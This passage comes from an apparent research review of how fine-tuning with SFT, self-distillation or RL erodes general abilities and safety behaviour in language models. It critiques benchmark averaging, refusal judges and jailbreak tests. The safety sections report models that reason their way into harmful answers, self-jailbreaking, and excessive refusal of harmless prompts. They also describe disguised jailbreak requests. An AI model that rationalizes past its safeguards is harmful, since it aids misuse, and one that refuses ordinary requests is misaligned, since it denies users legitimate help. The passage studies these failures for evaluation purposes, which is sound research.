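Shenfeld and colleagues averaged scores on six general tests. The model picks from given options in four (MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA) and writes an answer in the other two (IFEval and HumanEval). Chen and colleagues used IFEval, MMLU, Countdown, MATH and two safety tests, leaving out whichever task they had just trained the model on. Their models wrote an answer on every test, even MMLU, where they were prompted to reason before choosing an option. Joshi and colleagues combined the two lists, without Countdown, into nine categories, five of which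 need written answers.

Joshi and colleagues published a score for every category, so readers can calculate how far the same trained models' scores would have dropped on other suites. The table gives these drops, in points, for the 7B Qwen model with the SFT and SDFT settings that the joint rule selected. The five-test column is Chen and colleagues' suite without Countdown and with the multiple-choice form of MMLU.

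| New task | Method | Four multiple-choice tests | Six general tests | Five tests with maths and safety | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| | SDFT | 0.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| | SDFT | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 2.4 | 7.9 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
| | SDFT | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

After training on tool use, SDFT loses about one point less than SFT on the six general tests, but about one point more on the five-test suite. The five-test suite leaves out coding and TruthfulQA, where SDFT did better, and gives more weight to IFEval, where SDFT lost 12.7 points and SFT lost 7.4. A one-point difference may be noise. The bar exam results are less likely to be noise, because the drop for a single SFT setting ranges from 2.4 to 13.1 points depending only on the suite.

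A suite can also miss a large loss in a skill it doesn't test. The 14B model's MATH score fell by 19.6 points after SFT on the bar exam, compared with 4.0 after SDFT. The six general tests include no mathematics, and the average drop on them was 0.7 points for SFT and 0.3 for SDFT.

### Written answers and multiple choice

In many multiple-choice tests, a program reads the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For example, a model that has just learned to reply with tool calls might fail when asked to write the sum of the primes below 20, because it calls a calculator that doesn't exist. If the same question is multiple-choice, with the options 75, 77, 78 and 100, the model passes as long as it gives 77 the highest probability.

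At the highest learning rate in Joshi and colleagues' sweep, average scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on written-answer tests and by 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests, across all three new tasks and both SFT and SDFT. The same split appears at a lower learning rate, in the SFT setting for tool use where the 7B model's average on the six general tests fell by 10.7 points. The model's average fell by 24.9 points on the two written tests and by 3.6 on the four multiple-choice ones. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. TruthfulQA is an exception, since it is multiple-choice and the model's score on it fell by almost 12 points.

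If written tests make up a share $w$ of a suite, and the average drops are $d_W$ on written tests and $d_M$ on multiple-choice tests, the reported drop is

$$\Delta_d = w\,d_W + (1-w)\,d_M$$

Suppose a model loses 30 points on each written test and 5 on each multiple-choice test. Its average drop would be 13.3 points on the six general tests, 18.9 on the nine categories, and 30 on a suite with only written tests. Drops on Chen and colleagues' suite are therefore not comparable with drops on the one in *RL's Razor*, even for the same model.

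A suite of mostly multiple-choice tests favours whichever method does more damage to a model's ability to write good answers, because it misses most of that damage. In comparisons with GRPO, that method has usually been SFT. Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs on the 7B and 8B models lost at most 3.4 points on tests with written answers, so a multiple-choice suite would have missed little forgetting in those runs. If GRPO held up as well in *RL's Razor*, the paper's choice of tests favoured SFT, and the real gap may be wider than its frontiers suggest.

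### Lost knowledge or a changed format

A drop on a written test can mean that the model has lost the knowledge being tested, or that it still has it but answers in a form the test doesn't accept. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of the second, in models trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. Given the prompt "Hello, world!", a trained model replied with a carbohydrate value. Qwen3-8B recognized 99.6% of non-food prompts as unrelated to food before training and 10.7% afterwards. It seems unlikely that the model had lost the ability to distinguish a greeting from a meal.

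Tang and colleagues also tested eight models that other developers had fine-tuned on mathematics. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, these models averaged 56.0%, compared with 11.3% for the models they were fine-tuned from. On MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages, the fine-tuned models averaged 50.2%, compared with 90.6% for the original models. MGSM scoring relied on a fixed prefix before the answer, so the drop is more likely to come from trouble with the format or the languages than from a loss of arithmetic skill.

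Changing the prompt is the simplest way to tell lost knowledge from a failure to answer in the expected format. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested models whose developers had continued their pretraining on code or mathematics. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the questions were in a chat template with no examples, but much less when a few solved examples before each question showed the format. Some coding models had been answering general questions by writing a program that stored the right answer in a variable, where the scoring software couldn't find it.

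Strict answer formats tend to favour RL, because it mostly keeps to the model's own wording. RL-trained models can still score poorly under them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers trained with GRPO, did worse than its base model in many categories, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. When Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find the answers in the replies, the Qwen model's results stood out less.

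The prompt template may also affect how much forgetting a test measures. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their models in the same chat format, which probably brings out newly trained behavior more than a bare prompt does. Joshi and colleagues used no chat template when they repeated the evaluation from the self-distillation paper. Running each test with two templates would show how much of a drop depends on the template.

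Joshi and colleagues suggest a multiple-choice version of the same written test. If a model's written MATH score falls by 19 points but it still picks the right answers from a list, it probably retains much of the knowledge. This check is limited because recognizing a solution is easier than producing one. In coding, users want the model to write programs, so a model that can only recognize correct ones has lost a useful ability.

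Brief retraining is another check, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it can revive lost behaviour. A researcher could retrain the model on a few examples that show the old answer format but come from a different subject. Such examples can restore the format without teaching the answers, so a quick recovery would suggest that the knowledge had survived. Comparing how many examples are needed after SFT and after RL would also show which method's damage is easier to repair.

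Shenfeld and colleagues looked inside the models instead, because they recognized that benchmark scores can mix real loss with a mismatch in format. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the starting model and the trained models and recorded the activations. For each model, they then built a table of how similar every paragraph's activations were to every other paragraph's. If two paragraphs about rivers are close together in the starting model and far apart in the trained one, training has rearranged how the model represents them. They compared the tables with

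$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum K_{ij}\,L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum L_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ are the entries for paragraphs $i$ and $j$ in the two tables after centring. Each sum covers only pairs of paragraphs that are close neighbours in both models. A value of 1 means the two models arrange the paragraphs in the same way. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although their accuracy on the new task was similar.

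The models only processed these paragraphs as input, so answer format couldn't affect the result directly. The result is good evidence that SFT changed more than the model's style of reply, but much weaker evidence about how much knowledge the model lost, because a network can rearrange its features and still use them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' own digit experiment, changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly. The learning rate may also explain part of the gap, since Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates change a model's features more at the same SFT loss. Repeating the measurement on a retuned SFT run would show how much of the gap remains.

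A changed format is still a failure for someone using the model. Distinguishing it from lost knowledge matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix the format with a better prompt or a little more training but has to teach lost knowledge again.

### What averages leave out

Suppose two methods are tried on the same model, which answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 700 afterwards:

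| Questions | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 660 | 580 |
| Right before, wrong after | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong before, right after | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong before and after | 260 | 180 |
| Share of earlier right answers kept | 94.3% | 82.9% |

Both methods have a drop of zero, but B's model newly fails three times as many questions. Harmon and colleagues argue that gains on some questions don't cancel out losses on others, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore count newly failed and newly solved questions separately.

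Some of the changes will be luck. To allow for this, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that a model would newly fail through guessing alone. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, they use

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{post}}\right)$$

In the example, the model got 300 questions wrong before training. If it guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know, it probably also guessed about 100 right. The formula assumes that the model will get 30% of those lucky answers wrong the second time, the same as its overall error rate. Subtracting these 30 questions leaves 10 for A and 90 for B.

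This correction is probably too small, because a model that didn't know an answer before training often still won't know it afterwards. If it guesses again, it will be wrong 75% of the time. Guessing could then account for 75 newly failed questions, which is enough to explain all of A's but not all of B's 120.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found the same kind of cancellation in a real model. They trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on 256 medical questions and tested it on 512 questions from each of four older tests. After training, the model failed 3.56% of the questions that it had previously solved, or about 73 of the 2,048, and solved 3.61% that it had previously failed. Average accuracy therefore rose by 0.05 points, which doesn't reveal the losses.

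An average over several tests can also hide a large loss on one of them, so a developer who sees only the average might consider a training run safe. Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7B model on C-STANCE, a task of judging a text's stance, at five learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the model lost 2.0 points on average across the four older tests but 9.6 on the worst of them. At 0.000003, it lost 3.0 on average and 19.6 on the worst.

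Cho and colleagues used no RL, so their results can't show whether averages hide as much under RL. Harmon and colleagues made a broader but less controlled comparison of nearly 30 released models with the versions they came from, on close to 100 groups of questions. Training base models to reason led to large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low, but it was moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture. In a single average, the gains in mathematics would have offset the losses in culture.

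They found no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained by SFT and by RL, and concluded that the variety of the training data matters more than the method. This is a useful warning against expecting RL to protect a model in every real pipeline. But it isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the models also differed in their starting points, subjects and amounts of data, and their gains weren't matched. For example, Intellect-2, a model trained by RL, forgot very little but also hardly improved.

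Average benchmark scores favour whichever method changes more answers in both directions, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The similarity scores in *RL's Razor* suggest that this method might be SFT, but testing that would require counting the questions that SFT and RL runs with equal task gains newly get wrong.

### Correlated tests and weights

Scores in most of Joshi and colleagues' nine categories rise and fall together across settings, so three benchmarks were enough for choosing settings. For the same reason, drops in nine categories are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. This correlation favours neither method, but it can make a difference between them look more certain than it is.

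The correlations come from whole sweeps, including runs in which nearly everything got worse. At well-chosen settings, scores can fall in one category and rise in another. After training on chemistry with the joint rule's settings, SDFT lost 15.6 points on IFEval and gained 2.1 on coding.

The weight on each benchmark category matters most when scores in different categories change by different amounts. Even in an unweighted average, a category with more tests counts for more. Safety tests make up none of the suite in *RL's Razor*, two-ninths of Joshi and colleagues' suite, and two-fifths of Chen and colleagues' once they leave out the trained task. Giving IFEval more weight would make SFT look better relative to SDFT in the chemistry and tool-use comparisons, because SDFT lost more on IFEval in both. Giving mathematics more weight would make SDFT look better in the bar exam comparison, where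 SFT lost 19.4 points on MATH and SDFT lost only 2.3.

If GRPO loses little on any test, the weight given to each test affects its result less. Giving written tests more weight would then increase SFT's drop but leave GRPO's close to zero, which would favour RL. Publishing the score for each test, as Joshi and colleagues did for SFT and SDFT, lets developers apply the weights that suit their product.

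### When the new task overlaps with the old tests

MMLU covers 57 subjects, including chemistry and law. A model trained on chemistry or bar exam questions may therefore improve on part of MMLU, which can offset losses in other subjects. The comparison then favours whichever method teaches the model more about the shared subject, which may be SFT when a stronger model writes the demonstrations.

Overlap between the training task, Countdown, and the forgetting benchmark, MATH, probably favoured RL in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Careful arithmetic helps on both, and GRPO let the model practise it step by step, which the SFT demonstrations may not have done.

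Researchers can't always tell from a benchmark's subject whether it overlaps with the training task. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, its score on SVAMP, a test of arithmetic word problems, rose by about six points, compared with about one point after training on C-STANCE. Studies can account for such overlap by reporting related and unrelated tests separately.

### Tests that start near chance

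A score can't fall far if it starts close to what guessing would give. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $\kappa$ of the questions and guesses the rest from $k$ options. Its accuracy is

$$a = \kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{k}$$

so a change in knowledge of $\Delta\kappa$ changes accuracy by only

$$\Delta a = \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\Delta\kappa$$

A model that forgets the answers to 20% of the questions, and guesses when it has options to choose from, loses about 20 points on a test with written answers, 15 on a four-option test and 10 on WinoGrande, which has two options. The 7B Qwen model started at 71% on WinoGrande, so forgetting everything would lower its score by only about 21 points, to the 50% expected from guessing.

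Scores on written tests can't fall below zero. Once the Countdown score of Wang and colleagues' 3B model had fallen to 0.4%, it could hardly drop further, even if the model forgot more. Low starting scores therefore favour the method that forgets more, which in most of these comparisons is SFT.

Researchers can correct for this by dividing the drop by the largest drop possible:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{a_{\text{pre}} - a_{\text{post}}}{a_{\text{pre}} - c}$$

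where $c$ is the score from guessing, or zero for a written test. A fall of 5 points from 71% on WinoGrande is 24% of what the model could lose, while the same fall from 72% on MATH is 7%. The correction also magnifies noise. On a four-option test with a starting score of 30%, a chance difference of one point counts as a fifth of the ability, so a test that starts that low is better left out of the average.

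## Measuring whether safety behaviour survives

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to help with harmful requests even when its general abilities survive. When Joshi and colleagues trained the 14B Qwen model on chemistry by SFT, using settings chosen for both task gain and retention, its average on six general tests hardly changed. But its score on WildJailbreak, which tests resistance to disguised harmful requests, fell from 32.8% to 24.9%, a relative drop of about a quarter. *RL's Razor* measured forgetting on much the same six general tests, so it could have missed a similar loss under either RL or SFT.

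### What a safety score counts

WildJailbreak has 2,210 prompts. Most are harmful requests disguised with a story, a role or some other trick, such as asking for a play in which a burglar explains each step of a break-in. WildGuardTest has 1,725 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, with and without a disguise. HEx-PHI has 300 harmful instructions, 30 in each of ten categories that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

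A program can't check a refusal the way it can check an arithmetic answer, so a second language model judges the replies. Joshi et al. and Chen et al. used WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. They compared its verdicts with the test sets' labels, and higher scores are better. Ren et al. had GPT-4.1 rate the harmfulness of each reply to HEx-PHI from 1 to 5. Their attack success rate is the share of prompts whose reply got a 5, so lower is better, but a fairly harmful reply rated 4 counts the same as a refusal.

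Judges that look for refusals and judges that look for harmful content disagree about broken models:

| Reply to a harmful request | Judge looks for a refusal | Judge looks for harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | safe | safe |
| Usable instructions | unsafe | unsafe |
| Meaningless or unfinished text | unsafe | safe |
| A bare answer letter, such as "C" | unsafe | safe |

A model that can no longer write coherently may look safe on HEx-PHI and unsafe on a test that requires refusals. Neither result is much evidence of whether a coherent answer from the model would help the person asking. In the long SFT runs by Ren and colleagues, many answers ran towards the token limit after 20 steps, and an attack can then fail simply because the model doesn't reach a final answer. Reading a sample of replies, or reporting how many are incoherent, would show when this is happening.

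### Why needless refusals need their own test

Refusing everything is an easy way to do well on harmful prompts. Suppose a test counts a refusal as correct when the prompt is harmful and an answer as correct when it is harmless. If a share $h$ of the prompts are harmful, and the model refuses a share $r$ of the harmful prompts and a share $n$ of the harmless ones, its score is

$$S = h\,r + (1-h)(1-n)$$

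WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so $h$ is about 0.905. Three imaginary models would score as follows under this rule:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Usually tells them apart | 80% | 5% | 81.4% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |

The useless model scores 9 points higher than the careful one. Including some harmless prompts doesn't prevent this when they are such a small part of the total. The needless refusal rate, $n$, has to appear as a separate number, and neither Joshi and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report it.

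*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions, which improved their resistance to jailbreaks in most settings and made later safety training by SFT more effective. After the safety training, the models mostly kept their reasoning ability but refused more harmless prompts, which a jailbreak score alone would not have shown.

Averaging the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals into one number, as Lee and colleagues did in *THINKSAFE*, is better than leaving one out, but the average can still hide a rise in one rate if the other falls. With three tests of harmful answers and one of needless refusals, a model could cut harmful answers by 10 points on each of the three, refuse 30 points more of the harmless prompts, and end with the same average.

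### SFT against self-distillation

Joshi and colleagues published separate safety scores for SFT and SDFT. The runs in the table are those that the joint rule picked.

| Model | Trained on | WildJailbreak: SFT | WildJailbreak: SDFT | WildGuardTest: SFT | WildGuardTest: SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | nothing yet | 21.5 | 21.5 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| | Chemistry | 18.0 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
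| | Tool use | 17.6 | 15.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| | Bar exam | 10.7 | 11.8 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | nothing yet | 32.8 | 32.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| | Chemistry | 24.9 | 19.0 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| | Tool use | 26.6 | 23.2 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| | Bar exam | 15.2 | 16.7 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

Every run lowered both scores, although none of the training data concerned safety. After training on chemistry and tool use, SFT kept more jailbreak resistance than SDFT at both model sizes. After training on the bar exam, SDFT kept more on both tests.

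Some of these gaps are too small to trust. The final test has 1,910 WildJailbreak prompts and 1,425 WildGuardTest prompts, so a difference between two runs must be at least roughly 2 points to be significant. The chemistry gaps on WildJailbreak, 4.5 and 5.9 points, are well above that. SDFT's 5.7-point lead on WildGuardTest after the 7B model's bar exam training is too, but its small leads on WildJailbreak after bar exam training could be due to chance.

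The chemistry result on the 7B model counts against the idea that on-policy training inherently protects safety. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, yet SDFT lost more than twice as much jailbreak resistance (8.1 points against 3.6). SDFT also gained 2.4 points more on chemistry, so the runs aren't exactly matched on gain, but that difference seems too small to explain the extra loss of resistance. SDFT also lost more on IFEval, so it may have changed the general form of the model's replies more, and refusals along with it.

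The match is closer on tool use, where both 7B runs gained 28.5 points. SDFT kept slightly more ability on average over all nine categories (0.7 points), but SFT kept slightly more jailbreak resistance (1.9 points). A developer who chose the method with the better overall average would have picked the one that did slightly worse against jailbreaks.

The low starting scores also limit how much safety loss WildJailbreak can measure. If the scoring follows the rule above, a model that obeyed every prompt would still get 9.5%, so the 7B model could lose only about 12 points. It lost 10.9 of them (90%) after SFT on the bar exam and 9.8 (81%) after SDFT. In chemistry, the shares would be 30% for SFT and 67% for SDFT. A loss that looks modest in points could therefore mean that the model had lost most of its resistance to jailbreaks. A starting model that resists jailbreaks well would make a better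 test, because the two methods' scores could differ more.

These results also show a limit of the advice to save compute by testing only general knowledge, mathematics and WildGuardTest. After SFT on chemistry, the 14B model's scores on those three tests fell by 1.1, 1.1 and 2.0 points, while its WildJailbreak score fell by 7.9. Developers may still choose the same settings with these tests as with the full set, but the three tests don't measure how much jailbreak resistance the chosen run has lost.

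### What is known about RL

Chen and colleagues suggest that their findings could help developers preserve safety behaviour. But for SFT and GRPO they published only the average drop over all the untrained tasks, not the score on each safety test. Joshi and colleagues also published only this average when they re-ran four of the comparisons.

GRPO's averages are reassuringly close to zero, but gains on the other tests could be offsetting a loss of safety. The researchers have already run the safety tests, so checking this would require only the raw results, not new training.

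*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) measured how harmful models' replies were before and after training on reasoning tasks, across several starting models, sizes and training set-ups. Harmfulness barely changed after RL with checkable rewards but rose significantly after SFT.

This is the best direct evidence that RL's advantage extends to safety. However, the test compares each trained model with its own starting model, so it doesn't compare SFT and RL runs with equal task gains. The same pattern could appear if the SFT runs learned more or used too high a learning rate. The paper also supports its finding for RL with high p-values, which mean that the test detected no change. A small real increase in harmfulness could also produce high p-values.

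### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

Ren and colleagues found a case where ability and safety move in opposite directions. They trained the 14B base model on two versions of their mathematics data. One version included long reasoning traces, in which the larger model that wrote the solutions tries approaches, checks them and abandons those that fail. The other contained only the final step-by-step solutions.

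| Training | Maths | Science | Attack success on HEx-PHI | Replies with self-rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 41.8% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Solutions without traces | 82.4% | 48.3% | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Solutions with traces | 95.1% | 63.3% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Ten more of the 300 attacks succeeded after training without traces, which could be chance, compared with 101 more after training with traces. An 8B Qwen model and a 20B InternLM model showed the same pattern.

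The last column covers replies in which the model's reasoning justifies answering a harmful request. Before training, the model often gave a short refusal. After training on traces, it tended to begin with a warning, then reason that the request might serve an educational purpose, and finally give the harmful details with caveats. Ren and colleagues identified these replies with a program that searches the reasoning for certain phrases, including educational excuses, legal warnings and shifts towards accepting the goal. The program counted a reply only if it found more than two of these markers.

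Across checkpoints, self-rationalization and attack success had a correlation of 0.98 in the run with traces and a slightly negative correlation in the run without them. Ren and colleagues suspect that the traces teach the model to persist by trying another approach when one fails, so that it treats a refusal as another obstacle to overcome.

That explanation is plausible, but the phrase count is weak support for it. Longer reasoning has more room for three markers, whatever its content, so the count partly measures length. The training set with traces also contains far more text, and the model gained 17 points in maths from it, compared with 5 from the other. Some of the extra harm might come from more training rather than from the reasoning style. Comparing checkpoints with the same maths score would help to separate the two.

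The experiment started from models without instruction tuning, which had some tendency to refuse but hadn't gone through the safety training of a finished assistant. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the same kind of behaviour, in which models trained to reason on harmless problems use reasoning to get around their safety training. It also suggests that repairing the damage may take little data. An 8B Llama model whose training included only 50 examples of safety reasoning gave in to 8.1% of attacks on StrongREJECT and 24.6% on WildJailbreak.

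### Equal gain with unequal reasoning

Two runs can reach the same accuracy on a new task and differ in safety because one made the model reason at greater length. A model that has learned to reason at length about algebra also does so with other requests, including requests for malware. In Ren and colleagues' 4B model, the average reply to everyday requests in AlpacaEval grew from 596 tokens to about 3,200 after training with traces, but only to 621 after training without them.

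There is some evidence that deliberation itself affects safety scores. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B with and without visible reasoning on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers a reward model scores for safety from 0 to 1. On questions about deception, the model scored 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because the weights were identical in both modes.

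SFT on bare answers can shorten a model's reasoning, while RL can lengthen it if longer attempts earn more reward. How much RL can lengthen it depends on the limit on answer length during training. Joshi and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens in their GRPO re-runs, so the model had little chance to learn long deliberation. Ren and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens in their GRPO runs. Good safety results under the shorter limit wouldn't show that RL is safe under the longer one.

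The safety score also depends on which part of the reply the judge sees. Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning and had the judge score only the final answer. Jia and colleagues scored both the full reply and the final answer alone for a 7B reasoning model, and found the full reply markedly less safe. If users can read the reasoning, scoring only the answer favours whichever training method leads the model to put more of its harmful material in the reasoning.

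A good comparison would train copies of the same finished assistant to reason, one with SFT and one with RL, choose runs with equal gains in reasoning accuracy, and report successful attacks, needless refusals and reply length for each. It could then repeat the tests with the reasoning switched off or cut to the same length. If the safety gap disappeared, the length of the reasoning would be the likely cause, but if it remained, training would have changed the refusals themselves. Studies that match SFT and RL on reasoning accuracy and then test refusals seem to be rare. Ren and colleagues had models they could have used for a first attempt, but they published HEx-PHI scores only for SFT, and their SFT model was much better at maths than their GRPO models.

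### Training for safety is a different experiment

Several papers on SFT, RL and safety test whether training a model to be safer harms its reasoning. Safety is the new task in these experiments and reasoning is the ability at risk, so a better result for RL than for SFT doesn't show that RL on mathematics preserves refusals.

In *Beyond SFT*, for example, Jia and colleagues trained two reasoning models on prompts from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples. SFT used the written answers in the set, while RL used the model's own answers, scored by a separate reward model. AIR-Bench, the second safety test, measures how often the model refuses requests covering 314 types of risk. The reasoning column averages scores on their four mathematics and science tests.

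| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5 |
| | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5 |
| | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

RL scored higher than SFT on safety and average reasoning for both models, but SFT on the same prompts did not lower average reasoning either. The clear losses came from SFT on two other datasets, R2D-R1 and SafeChain. Training on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's reasoning average to 59.9, and training on SafeChain also made that model less safe, cutting its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. The paper's broader claim that SFT damages reasoning therefore depends heavily on the training data.

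The SFT runs on STAR-1 also used a single learning rate and a batch size of 256. Five epochs on about 1,000 examples gave only around 20 updates, so a better-tuned run might have become safer. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so some of RL's lead could come from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Jia and colleagues report no test of needless refusals that would rule this out.

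Other starting models can lose far more reasoning accuracy when trained on the same safety data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a 7B reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on three safety datasets with ordinary SFT. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7% with STAR-1 and to 18.5% with a set of direct refusals. When the paper's method first refined the refusal data to suit the model better, accuracy after SFT was 48.7%, and safety was about as good or better. Most of the loss from direct refusals was therefore avoidable without RL. Better-suited answers similarly reduced forgetting when the new task was a puzzle or mathematics.
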